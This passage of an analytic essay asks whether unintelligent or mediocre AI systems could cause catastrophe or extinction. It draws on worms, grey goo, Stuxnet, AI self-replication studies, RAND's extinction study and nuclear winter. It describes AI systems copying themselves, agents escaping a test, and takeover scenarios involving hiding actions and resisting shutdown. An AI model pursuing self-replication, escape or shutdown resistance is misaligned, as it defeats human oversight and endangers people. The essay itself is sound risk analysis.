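Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same machine. In a hypothetical case, a computer gains one extra copy of the worm for every seven checks and shuts down once a week. Seven checks a week would add one copy before the shutdown, and 70 checks an hour would add 1,680. Each extra copy also searches for other machines, which leads to more checks.

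The worm slowed or crashed computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres. It reportedly infected up to 6,000 of the more than 60,000 computers then on the internet (GAO, 1989). Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. No organisation was in charge of the whole internet, which made it harder to coordinate a response and distribute fixes. University experts still removed the worm from most sites within two days.

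Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. GAO found no sign of permanent damage, but warned that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage. Morris failed to stop his worm even though he wanted to and had the knowledge to do it, and defenders usually can't count on that kind of help from a program's author.

### Grey goo

A machine that built copies of itself from physical materials could do much more direct harm than a computer worm. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described tiny machines that build things molecule by molecule. He warned that artificial "bacteria" of this kind might spread like pollen and destroy all life on Earth within days. They would need no more intelligence than real bacteria to do this. The idea became known as "grey goo".

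Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how fast this could happen. Robert Freitas, who worked for the nanotechnology company Zyvex, estimated that a minimal machine would contain about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. With nothing to slow it, one such machine could turn the carbon in every living thing into copies of itself in about 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours. He then considered what would slow it:

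- Distance: machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would need almost a month to spread around the world from one place. An attacker who released them in a million places could cut this to about 40 minutes.
- Materials: the designs of the time needed much more sulphur than living things contain. Waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower.
- Heat: building each kilogram of machine would release about 100 million joules of heat. If the machines copied themselves too quickly, they would boil or burn the plants they were feeding on.
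- Regrowth: the machines would have to consume somewhere between 0.4 and 10 percent of all living matter each year just to outpace its natural recovery.

Heat is the most important of these limits. Freitas calculated that the machines would need about 20 months to consume all life if they warmed the Earth by no more than about 4°C, roughly the warming he thought people would notice immediately. By his own equations, however, the last doubling alone would take about 20 months, and the earlier doublings together would take about as long again. Faster machines would be hotter and easier to detect.

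This limit depends on the machines wasting energy as heat. If they released only a thousandth as much, they could complete the last doubling in about 17 minutes without boiling the water around them. Freitas knew of no design that efficient. Early detection would also be useless without a way to destroy the machines. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle thought effective defences were feasible but would take a lot of work to build. The computer scientist Bill Joy had objected in 2000 that a defensive shield made of similar machines might malfunction and attack living things.

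Freitas thought grey goo was highly unlikely to arise by accident, because a machine that could digest every kind of living thing would be extremely hard to design. In the near term, he worried more about a simpler machine that could consume only one common material. His example was a machine that consumed tyre rubber and asphalt and was carried from road to road by vehicles. Such a machine would be narrow even by the standards of the dumb-AI scenario, but it could still ruin the world's transport.

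Drexler came to think that nobody needed to build self-copying machines. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he reported that he and Chris Phoenix had found that machines that don't copy themselves can manufacture things from molecules more simply and efficiently. Factory equipment doesn't need to survive in a forest and feed on leaves. This is a good reason to think ordinary industry would not produce grey goo by mistake, but it does not rule out someone building it as a weapon. No such machine exists as of 2026.

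### AI systems that copy themselves

An AI model is also software, so an agent might be able to install a working copy of itself on another computer. Early evaluations mostly tested separate parts of this task, and AI systems lacked the planning and persistence to complete some of them. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports the first test of the whole task and concludes that existing systems could do it.

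Other researchers found this evidence less convincing. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of dangerous properties in AI systems. Two covered self-copying and had opposite findings, and the researchers rated the evidence as "speculative". The rating refers to the quality of the evidence, not to how likely AI systems are to copy themselves.

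Their review covers models released up to mid-2025, which are far behind those of late 2026. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in July 2026 showed that newer models can break into outside computers, although installing a working copy there is a further step. Uuk and colleagues also noted that fully realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly. Researchers could be certain whether an AI system can spread across the internet only by letting it try.

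Large AI models are slower to spread than worms because of their size. A 400-gigabyte model is about a billion times as large as Slammer. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 53 minutes, so even under ideal conditions it would double far more slowly than Slammer did. The model also needs powerful, specialised computers, which are much scarcer than ordinary ones. Smaller models are easier to copy and run but less capable.

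Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, replied that even a large model might copy itself unnoticed, because several organisations have failed to notice thieves copying hundreds of gigabytes of data. They were concerned about military AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks by themselves. Unlike a rogue drone, such an agent doesn't run out of fuel or ammunition. It is easy to switch off on one computer, but if it has spread widely, defenders can't be sure that they have found every copy. If they have a 99 percent chance of finding each of 1,000 copies, they will miss 10 on average, and those could spread again.

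Dubber and Lazar described agents that can plan, which go beyond the dumb-AI scenario. But their argument about removing every copy applies equally to a simple worm.

### The limits on an unintelligent replicator

Defenders don't always have to find every copy, though. Real machines wear out, as Freitas and Merkle noted, and people switch off infected computers. Whether a replicator (anything that copies itself) spreads or dies out depends on R, the average number of new copies that each copy makes before it stops working. After g rounds of copying, the number of active copies is:

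N = N₀ × R^g

If R is 1.1, then 1,000 copies become almost 14 million after 100 rounds, provided there are enough hosts. If R is 0.9, they will almost certainly have died out. Defenders can therefore win by keeping R below 1. To do this in advance, they have to protect a share of the hosts greater than:

1 − 1/R

To stop a self-copying program from spreading, defenders need to protect a third of the hosts if R, the average number of hosts each copy infects, is 1.5, and 99 percent if R is 100. At its early speed, each copy of the Slammer worm would have infected hundreds of machines in the hour that people took to respond, so more than 99 percent of the vulnerable machines would have needed the fix beforehand.

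An unintelligent replicator also stops spreading when it runs out of hosts. Slammer could infect only machines with a particular fault in one company's software. This limit gives little protection if people cannot live without the hosts. A worm that could infect the software in most of the world's power stations would stop spreading only after it had reached most of them, and a disease that can infect almost everyone would stop only after it had reached most people. Fast worms also threaten rare software, which used to be fairly safe because slow worms seldom found it. Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of only 20,000 vulnerable machines in under an hour.

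People can also patch the fault that lets the replicator in, but this fails if they work too slowly or don't install the patch. Computer owners were leaving known faults unrepaired in 1989, which GAO blamed on neglect and lack of expertise. Many still were in 2017, when the WannaCry worm spread through a fault that Microsoft had fixed two months before. According to Dubber and Lazar, WannaCry and NotPetya, another worm of that year, together caused more than $14 billion in damage, though neither could adapt. That was less than 0.02 percent of the world's economic output that year, so even very costly worms have fallen far short of a global catastrophe. Patching can also fail if the replicator blocks the network that people need to distribute the patch, as the Morris worm blocked its author's message.

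A replicator without intelligence can adapt only by variation and selection. Some copies must differ by accident, and one of the differences must happen to get around a defence. Suppose this happens once in a billion copies. A worm with 75,000 copies would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing such a variant, while a replicator with a trillion copies would produce about 1,000. Biological viruses exist in enormous numbers and make frequent copying errors, so they often escape people's immunity. Computers copy software almost perfectly, and most random changes to a program break it, so one good patch usually stops every copy of a worm.

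This limit no longer applies if something with better judgement redesigns the replicator. A capable AI model might rewrite its own code to get around a patch, though it would then no longer be unintelligent in the relevant sense. A human attacker can also study why a worm failed and release a new version, in which case the worm itself can stay as simple as Slammer.

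## When people supply the planning

A person who redesigns a computer worm each time it fails does the planning that the worm cannot do. A far more capable system could become dangerous in the same way. The dangerous systems Carlsmith describes combine advanced capabilities with planning and strategic awareness, but a system with only the capabilities might do as much damage if a person decided what it should do and when.

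The term for such a system is a "planning zombie". It carries out individual tasks better than any human expert, but it cannot choose a series of them or judge how others will respond. The name comes from the philosopher David Chalmers's zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like conscious people but experience nothing. (The comparison is loose, because a planning zombie would behave quite differently from a planner as soon as its user left the room.)

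### The paperclip maximizer with a human planner

In Nick Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, people give a very intelligent machine the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The machine plans ahead and turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips, including people. In the modified version, the machine is still superb at production but can't plan, so a person who wants power does four jobs for it:

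- Planning: breaking the aim into steps that the machine can carry out.
- Judgement: guiding the machine whenever it has to assess a rival or a risk.
- Concealment: hiding the work and keeping others from interfering.
- Expansion: putting more copies of the machine to work as the person's power grows.

The person in charge may escape, but the result is the same for everyone else, who either die or lose all control over their future.

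Bostrom's machine seeks power because power helps it make paperclips. When a person supplies the planning, that person wants power from the start, and a machine's skill at making paperclips would be little help in getting it. The machine would have to excel at something like hacking or weapons research.

In a more realistic example, an intelligence agency uses an AI system to break into foreign governments' networks, spread false information and make other countries dependent on services that only the agency can provide. The agency's officers decide when to act, when to hide and how to respond to countermeasures. But the system in this example is also extraordinarily skilled at strategic analysis, which is much of what a planning zombie is supposed to lack. Without that skill, the officers would have to do the analysis themselves, at human speed.

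### Stuxnet

The main historical comparison is Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010. Several news organisations have reported that the United States and Israel built it, though neither government has openly admitted this. It worked as follows:

1. It spread on USB drives, which let it reach computers with no internet connection.
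2. On each computer it looked for Siemens software that programs industrial controllers. If it found none, it stayed inactive.
3. If it found controllers with the right configuration, it changed their instructions so that the centrifuges they ran would break.
4. It showed the plant's operators normal readings while this happened.

Stuxnet could not have chosen Natanz or worked out why anyone would want to attack it. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* estimated that a core team of five to ten people developed it over six months, which is two and a half to five person-years of work, not counting management, testing or the equipment needed to imitate the target. According to Langner's *To kill a centrifuge*, the worm contained two different attacks. Its makers began with a complex one that raised the pressure inside the centrifuges, and later switched to a simpler one that changed the speed of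 their rotors.

Stuxnet therefore shows that software can carry out a plan it had no part in making, but it is much weaker evidence that such software could cause a catastrophe. It reportedly destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, almost a fifth of Iran's total. But up to 10 percent of these machines broke each year anyway, or up to 500 in a plant with 5,000, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet take out 1000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant?* The institute also found that Iran's output of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, though the centrifuges still performed far below their design. Lewis (2020) quotes a claim that the operation set Iran back by a year and a half or two years. Output could have risen despite that delay if it would otherwise have risen faster.

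Lindsay concluded in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that weapons like Stuxnet are so complex to build that they mainly help strong states against weaker ones, and that defence is easier than most people think. An AI system that could do the programming would weaken the first conclusion, but it would not by itself supply the secret details of the target.

Stuxnet also escaped from its target, apparently because of a programming error, and infected more than 100,000 computers. It did little harm to most of them because they lacked the configuration it was designed to attack. This protected bystanders far more than the makers' other safeguard, which limited each infected computer to spreading the worm to three others. That limit could not stop the worm by itself because it still allowed each computer to infect more than one other. At the maximum rate, the worm would have passed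 100,000 computers in 11 rounds.

### Does the person plus the machine count as a planner?

A person and a planning zombie together can plan, so one could object that the pair meets all of Carlsmith's conditions and that his argument already covers them. This is correct as a matter of definition. The reply is that it still matters in practice who does the planning:

- Prevention: laws, police and treaties can restrain people, while keeping a machine from pursuing dangerous aims of its own is a technical problem that nobody has fully solved.
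- Detection: the person has to send the machine instructions, and investigators might find them.
- Scale: one person can direct only a limited number of machines.

The point about prevention applies well to criminals but only weakly to governments, such as the one that runs the agency in the example. Detection depends on where the machine runs. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* discusses how hard it would be to trace a pandemic to an AI model. The company that hosts the model may not have kept the conversations, or may prefer to hide them. An attacker could also divide the work among several accounts, or use a downloaded model that no company monitors.

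The point about scale is the most convincing. Suppose a person can make 50 good decisions a day and each machine needs five of them. That person can direct ten machines, while a machine that plans for itself could run as 10,000 copies. The reply therefore shows that the two cases differ, but it also shows that the human-directed version is usually less dangerous. This undermines the claim that a person's direction makes a planning zombie as dangerous as a planner.

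### Is it ordinary misuse?

AI arguably differs from earlier weapons because one system can be useful in many fields at once, copying it costs almost nothing, and it can keep improving. This is the reply to the objection that the danger isn't new, since people have always been able to misuse powerful tools and a nuclear weapon can't plan either.

None of these differences makes this a new kind of danger. Breadth is hard to reconcile with the idea of a planning zombie, because a system that excels at research, persuasion and military analysis could probably plan too. The ease of copying is a real difference, but every copy needs a computer to run on, and defenders can also make copies.

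A better reply is that a machine can replace accomplices. Suppose a plot needs 500 people and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is:

0.99^500 ≈ 0.007

If machines do most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance rises to about 90 percent. Real plotters choose people for loyalty, and many regimes have found thousands willing to kill. Even so, some officials and soldiers refuse orders, while a planning zombie would refuse only if its builders had trained it to.

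On the same argument, a planning zombie might arrive years earlier than a machine that plans, because it needs fewer abilities, and this would leave people less time to prepare. By late 2026 this prediction looks wrong for the strongest AI models, which plan long tasks for themselves. *LLMs as a planning overhang* had described a language model that was almost the reverse of a planning zombie, because it was getting better at planning but had no goals it was trying to maximise.

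Recent cyberattacks fit that description better. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* reports that in 2025 Anthropic partially disrupted an operation in which an agent using Claude Code did most of the work by itself. AI agents also helped attackers break into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. People chose the goals, but the agents could work out many of the steps.

### Could people recover?

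If a tyrant used a powerful machine to take control, everyone else would lose power permanently, and nobody except the tyrant would have chosen it. This would be true even if the enormous suffering he might cause ended one day. He might also decide to kill everyone else because they were a threat or because their lives did not matter to him.

This reply partly assumes what it needs to prove. It says that the tyranny would be permanent, but tyrants die and their successors quarrel, and a machine that can't plan could not hold on to power for them. If a regime has a 2 percent chance of falling each year, its chance of lasting a century is:

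0.98^100 ≈ 0.13

Machines might make a regime more stable by replacing the soldiers who could rebel against it. If they cut the yearly chance of collapse to 0.1 percent, the regime would have a 90 percent chance of lasting a century and a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. Such a reduction is possible, but nobody has shown that a planning zombie could achieve it. The reply is stronger for extinction, which is permanent by definition. However, few people who want to rule the world also want to kill everyone in it, and a tyrant who did so would soon have machines that needed repair and nobody to repair them.

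### When people fail to stop a mediocre system

People can also make a system dangerous by doing nothing. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, argues that writers on AI risk neglect this possibility. The essay is about whether a moderately intelligent machine could defeat a civilisation that handles new dangers badly, whereas most stories about an AI takeover involve a very intelligent machine and a fairly competent civilisation.

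The AIs in the paper are more capable than those in the dumb-AI scenario. They are slightly better than people in the fields that matter and can do original science, but they can't rapidly improve themselves or overpower everyone at once. In the paper's main example, they work with human sympathisers on a "supervirus". The research is slow and needs many experiments, and some of it appears on public blogs. Some people are worried but lack the power to stop the work, and those who could stop it are busy, unconvinced or helping.

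Other possibilities in the essay include a government ordering a company to switch off its safety measures, thieves passing a laboratory's secrets to people who don't care about safety, and companies rejecting a safety technique because it raises costs by 2 percent. The essay cites real mistakes as evidence of human incompetence. At OpenAI, for example, a programming error reversed the score a model received in training. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

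Such mistakes show that skilled people can be careless, but not that thousands of people would ignore a plague being developed openly. The OpenAI error did little harm, and its results were obvious as soon as anyone looked.

A commenter on the essay made a stronger objection. AI development depends on chip factories, research laboratories and a working internet, so a modest disaster might stop it before a worse one could happen. In the commenter's example, bots become good at hacking but remain bad at writing secure software. Viruses and scams make the internet almost unusable, hidden faults spread through the programs that researchers rely on, and people return to paper. Hardly anyone can then develop AI on a large scale.

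Suppose that each year there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that stops AI development and a 1 percent chance of one that destroys civilisation, and that the two never happen in the same year. The chance that the worse one comes first is:

1 / (10 + 1) ≈ 0.09

This is fairly reassuring if the stop is permanent. But if people rebuild each time and return to the same risks, the chance that civilisation has ended by the seventh disaster is:

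1 − (10/11)^7 ≈ 0.49

The objection is also stronger for some dangers than for others. A decaying internet would damage AI development gradually, while a virus might go unnoticed until someone released it. Another commenter hoped for a near miss with severe damage, because it would make organisations more careful.

### When hype puts weak AI in charge

In a dystopian story set in the near future, the AI is less capable than people. A company called Vastum buys an architecture firm and replaces 99 percent of its architects with a chatbot. The chatbot only fills in a form, which an ordinary program turns into a building made of standard rooms. When customers become frustrated, underpaid workers secretly take over from the chatbot.

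One developer uses Vastum's service to design an apartment block. The basement is in the wrong place for the pipes, there is no boiler room, the windows let in too much heat and the residents have constant mould. The developer still makes a larger profit than he would have with a human architect, because the service is cheap and other people live with the faults. Vastum loses money on every job but keeps attracting investors, who expect the AI to improve.

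Other industries copy the idea. Companies say the experts are only protecting their own jobs, and the few experts who remain spend their time correcting the machines' mistakes. Aircraft crash after 90 percent of air traffic controllers lose their jobs. A believer in the technology then takes charge of military reform and connects an AI early-warning system to America's nuclear weapons. The system has performed well in more than a million hours of simulations, and a chatbot has told him ten times that it is safe. A few months later, the system mistakes escaped balloons for missiles and starts a nuclear war.

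Both of his safety checks are weaker than they sound. Even if the system had made no errors in a million hours, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three per million hours, by a standard statistical rule. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so this allows up to:

3 × 8,760 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.026 errors a year

That works out to one false attack warning every 38 years, but only if the simulations were realistic. The chatbot's ten assurances are little better evidence than one, because a model that has misunderstood the danger will probably misunderstand it each time.

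The story's author thinks it very unlikely to come true. Many people dislike AI and would demand regulation long before the end, so the plot works only if a small group of very rich people gains control of politics and the media. People have also corrected such mistakes. An American charity for people with eating disorders replaced its helpline with a chatbot, but soon withdrew it after it gave dieting advice.

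The scenario still has some advantages over most stories of AI catastrophe. It doesn't require the AI to have hidden aims, since even an AI that wanted only to help would be dangerous. Better AI wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because people's confidence in it may grow faster than its abilities. The assumption that AI would stay mediocre now looks wrong, but a government could still trust an AI that excels at mathematics with a job it does poorly.

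### Would warning shots help?

A warning shot is a smaller disaster that leads people to prevent a larger one. The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, argued that flawed AI makes such warnings very likely, because the most overconfident attacker moves first. (Leeroy Jenkins is a video-game player who ruins his team's careful plan by charging in early.)

In one of titotal's simulations, developers release hostile AIs over five years. As the technology improves, the preparation an AI needs for a successful attack falls from ten years to one, and AIs estimate that time more accurately. In 10,000 runs, the first attack typically came after 1.7 years, and the attacker's preparation was 7.6 years too short. But with only three attackers, the first to attack had a decent chance of being ready. When titotal spread the releases over 50 years and had the necessary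 preparation fall from 100 years to one, later and better AIs succeeded before the early ones had tried.

An AI can cause an incident that serves as a warning without being hostile. People who overrate their AI may use it in a clumsy crime, and most criminals have smaller aims than taking over the world, such as stealing a company's money. Even an AI with benign goals could cause such an incident. In titotal's examples, a military drone mistakes paintball players for soldiers, and a delivery program sends smallpox to a food laboratory.

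A disaster does not always lead to a useful response. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists the conditions for one. The event must happen early enough to matter, and it must be shocking, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it and respond by restricting AI instead of buying more of it. Somebody must also have a workable policy ready. A pandemic would probably not meet these conditions, according to the essay, because its origin might stay uncertain and people would want AI to help find a cure. The essay concludes that there may never be a warning shot that works.

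Suppose that, once a disaster has happened, each of the other seven conditions has a 70 percent chance of being met. The chance that all seven are met is:

0.7^7 ≈ 0.08

One disaster would then probably not produce an effective response, but 20 separate ones would have about an 82 percent chance of producing at least one. This is the best argument for titotal's optimism, but it fails if people get used to disasters, because each one is then less likely to shock them than the one before.

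Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a different objection in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence would not make clumsy mistakes, so any clear disaster will come from a much dumber AI. Companies could then claim that the solution is more intelligent AI. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that COVID-19 did not lead the world to ban the riskiest research on viruses, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to.

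Their objection is strong if the aim is to prevent superintelligence, but much weaker if the danger is dumb AI. When automated trading fails, people learn directly about automated trading and don't have to draw conclusions about a very different machine. Regulators introduced trading pauses for individual shares within weeks of the 2010 flash crash, and Boeing redesigned MCAS after two crashes. Warnings help least with systems that rarely act, such as an automatic nuclear launcher, because the first failure might be the catastrophe.

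### The machine's share of the danger

Suppose a would-be tyrant has a 1 percent chance of seizing a country alone and a 10 percent chance with a planning zombie, which would do nothing without him. Removing the machine would cut the danger by 9 percentage points, and removing the tyrant would cut it by all 10. These add up to 19, although the whole danger is only 10. Game theorists use the Shapley value to divide a joint result like this. It averages what each party adds over every order in which they could join:

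machine: (0 + 9) / 2 = 4.5

tyrant: (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5

By this measure, the machine accounts for a little under half of the danger. The machine's share is harder to separate with Stuxnet because its makers wrote their whole plan into it, but the worm had no aims or judgement of its own. The machine's share is larger in the low-competence scenarios, where the AIs have bad goals and do much of the research, although they still need people to help them or ignore what they are doing.

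People are mostly responsible for the balloon war. The AI made the fatal mistake, but any warning system makes mistakes, and somebody chose to connect this one directly to the missiles, with no officer like Petrov in between.

Dividing the blame sometimes doesn't identify anyone who could have prevented the disaster alone. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* contains more stories like the one about automated companies that make the planet unlivable, in which no single person or machine is the cause. Suppose 100 companies automate their work, and 50 doing so would be enough to cause a disaster. No company's decision makes a difference on its own. The Shapley value gives each company 1 percent of the blame, but preventing the disaster would require at least 51 of them not to automate.

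## Whether such a catastrophe could end humanity

A disaster that killed nine people in ten would still leave about 820 million alive. Extinction is much harder to cause, because the last people alive are the hardest to kill. They may live on remote islands, have large stores of food or be immune to a disease. Anyone who thinks a dumb system could cause extinction has to explain how those people would die too.

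### From a first failure to extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divided one possible path from an AI failure to the end of humanity into steps:

1. An AI system, or somebody using one, starts a dangerous process.
2. The process has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. People fail to stop them.
5. The damage becomes a catastrophe for civilisation as a whole.
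6. The survivors fail to preserve or rebuild what they need.
7. Humanity dies out or suffers another permanent loss, such as a collapse from which civilisation can never recover.

Some steps may happen together, but each needs its own evidence. Showing that a fault can spread through a power grid, for example, does not show that people could never repair the grid. Knight Capital's router reached the third step when its trades disturbed the prices of dozens of stocks, and the company's staff then stopped it. An automatic nuclear launcher could get past the fourth step within an hour.

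Sienicki and Sienicki pointed out that a system can make an enormous error without any strategic competence, because it may not have to outwit anybody. It may not even have to keep running, since one action could start failures that continue without it. This argument is convincing for the early steps. The sixth step is different because survivors respond. They move, ration food and repair machines, and a process that cannot adapt to them has to be destructive enough to make these efforts useless. Sienicki and Sienicki accepted that their argument does not show that moderately capable systems could cause extinction.

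### The RAND study

In May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they did not ask whether an AI would try to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed. They examined three methods:

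- Nuclear weapons: the team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction, even with all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. People are too widely dispersed for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.
- Pathogens: a combination of engineered diseases could probably kill almost everyone who caught them. However, some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to infect them or kill them in another way. The team could not rule out extinction.
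- Geoengineering: people could survive ordinary climate change by moving, if necessary to the poles. But a few hundred million tonnes of much more powerful greenhouse gases would make the whole planet too hot. Industry can already produce such gases, and they last for hundreds or thousands of years.

The geoengineering result may refute the team's hypothesis. According to passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the report called geoengineering "a true extinction threat", though it was unclear how AI would help carry it out.

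The pathogen result depends partly on simple arithmetic. If a disease killed 99.99 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people, the number of survivors would be:

8,200,000,000 × (1 − 0.9999) = 820,000

Vermeer thought that even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A disease would therefore have to kill more than 99.9999 percent of humanity to leave too few people for a recovery.

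| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99999999% | About 1 |

The number of survivors matters less than where they are. If everyone had the same 1 in 10,000 chance of living, a city of 10 million people would have 1,000 survivors, but a town of 10,000 would have one. Many of the 820,000 survivors would be alone, and some would starve or never find anyone else. An island community of 5,000 that the disease never reached would have a much better chance of lasting than 5,000 people scattered across a continent.

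### Which abilities a dumb system lacks

The RAND team concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had four abilities.

| What the AI would need | Would a dumb system have it? |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | No |
| Control of key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants | Yes, if people connected it to them |
| The ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions | No, though a fast system with enough control might not need help |
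| The ability to keep working without people | Not for long, because people supply its power and repairs |

A dumb system would therefore have at most one of the four, unless it improved itself until it was no longer dumb. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives a similar list of what AI would need to escape human control, including long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. Both lists include access to real-world systems, which is the easiest item for people to give an AI.

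Bombs and diseases would probably leave some people alive, so an AI that used them to cause extinction would have to continue after the first attack. An objective would give it a reason to do so. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did not need an objective because a single impact was enough.

Of the threats on RAND's list, greenhouse gases are the most like an asteroid, because they would affect everyone once released. A dumb system would find it very hard to make enough of them. A runaway factory producing 100,000 tonnes a year would need 3,000 years to make 300 million tonnes. The RAND team thought nobody could make enough unintentionally, because the producer would have to hide the production from observers.

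This assumes that observers would stop it. If automated companies made the gases for profit, people might notice and still fail to act. That failure would be strange, since the planet would be visibly heating up, but it wouldn't require any machine to have a secret plan. The quantity needed is less than the plastic that people produce each year, so an industry a tenth the size of the plastics industry could make it within a decade.

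### Deaths from nuclear war and famine

A mistaken nuclear launch is the clearest way for a dumb system to kill a large share of humanity, and most of the deaths might come from hunger. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains how burning cities could send smoke into the stratosphere, where there is no rain to wash it out. The smoke would spread around the world, block sunlight for several years and cool the surface. Harvests would then fail even in countries that no bomb had hit.

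Estimates of the deaths vary widely. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, cites calculations by Xia and colleagues that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Those are about a quarter and three-fifths of humanity, both well above the one-tenth threshold for a global catastrophe.

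Brian Toon, who helped develop the theory of nuclear winter, lectured on it at Stanford in October 2026. According to the lecture announcement, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions of people, about ten times as many as fallout. Environmental changes and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many as the explosions, a number close to the world's population.

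The highest estimates depend on several assumptions:

- Soot: Xia and colleagues' figure for a war between Russia and the United States assumes 150 million tonnes of soot. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* uses the same amount but notes that it is only one possible outcome. The real amount would depend on how many cities burned, how much smoke they produced and how much of it rose high enough.
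- Trade: Xia and colleagues assumed that countries would stop trading food. Continued trade would save people in countries that could no longer grow enough.
- Adaptation: people might change what they grow and eat. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* argues that the long-term effects depend crucially on this, and describes research into foods that could replace failed crops. Field trials under simulated nuclear winter conditions would make the estimates more reliable.

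The amount of soot is the most disputed of these. Reisner and colleagues, whom the same 2025 review cites, predicted that fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely, so the effects would be milder. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, described scientists as divided. The disagreement matters less for estimates of the explosions' direct effects, which are relatively easy to calculate.

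The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent assessment requested by Congress, found that the uncertainty was greatest for the fires and their smoke, and for how people would respond. The uncertainty also accumulates from one stage to the next. Suppose the amount of soot is the product of four quantities, and scientists are typically wrong about each by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the soot estimate is typically wrong by a factor of four. If the estimate were 40 million tonnes, the true amount could easily be 10 million or 160 million. If all four errors go the same way, the estimate is wrong by a factor of 16.

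The National Academies' assessment excludes fallout, so it does not cover every way a nuclear war could kill people. At the assessment's launch, the organisation said researchers should pay more attention to the range of possible outcomes and less to extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) reports that a United Nations scientific panel is now updating the evidence.

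If Xia and colleagues are right, up to about 3 billion people would survive a war between Russia and the United States. According to the 2025 review, a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Toon's upper range implies far fewer survivors, but a death toll "approaching" the world's population could still leave tens of millions of people alive. The case for a global catastrophe is therefore strong, but extinction would depend on what happened to the survivors.

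### A system without plans does not hunt survivors

The best argument against extinction is that a dumb system would not notice that anyone was left. Suppose humanity lives in 10,000 communities that have cut themselves off from each other, and a disaster has a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance that it destroys all of them is:

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

That is about 1 in 22,000, and on average ten communities would survive. A strategic planner could search for those ten and attack again. If the second attack were as effective as the first, the chance that every community would be gone after both is:

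(1 − 0.001²)^10,000 ≈ 0.99

One more attack therefore changes extinction from very unlikely to almost certain. The example favors the attacker, since no known weapon has a 99.9 percent chance of destroying every isolated community on Earth.

A system can search for people without having a plan. An autonomous drone could look for body heat, and a virus finds new hosts without any intelligence. But the drone would need fuel, the virus could not reach an island that nobody visited, and neither would detect that it had missed someone and try another method.

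The calculation also assumes that the communities' fates are independent. The argument is therefore strong against bombs, disease and other weapons that have to reach people place by place. It is weaker against greenhouse gases or anything else that could make the whole planet unlivable, because isolation gives far less protection against a change that could kill every community at once.

### Permanent collapse

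*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential risk, a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. This includes a collapse from which humanity never recovers, even if some people live on for thousands of years.

Sienicki and Sienicki separated the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that its effects are permanent:

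chance of permanent loss through a catastrophe = chance of the catastrophe × (1 − chance of avoiding permanent loss afterwards)

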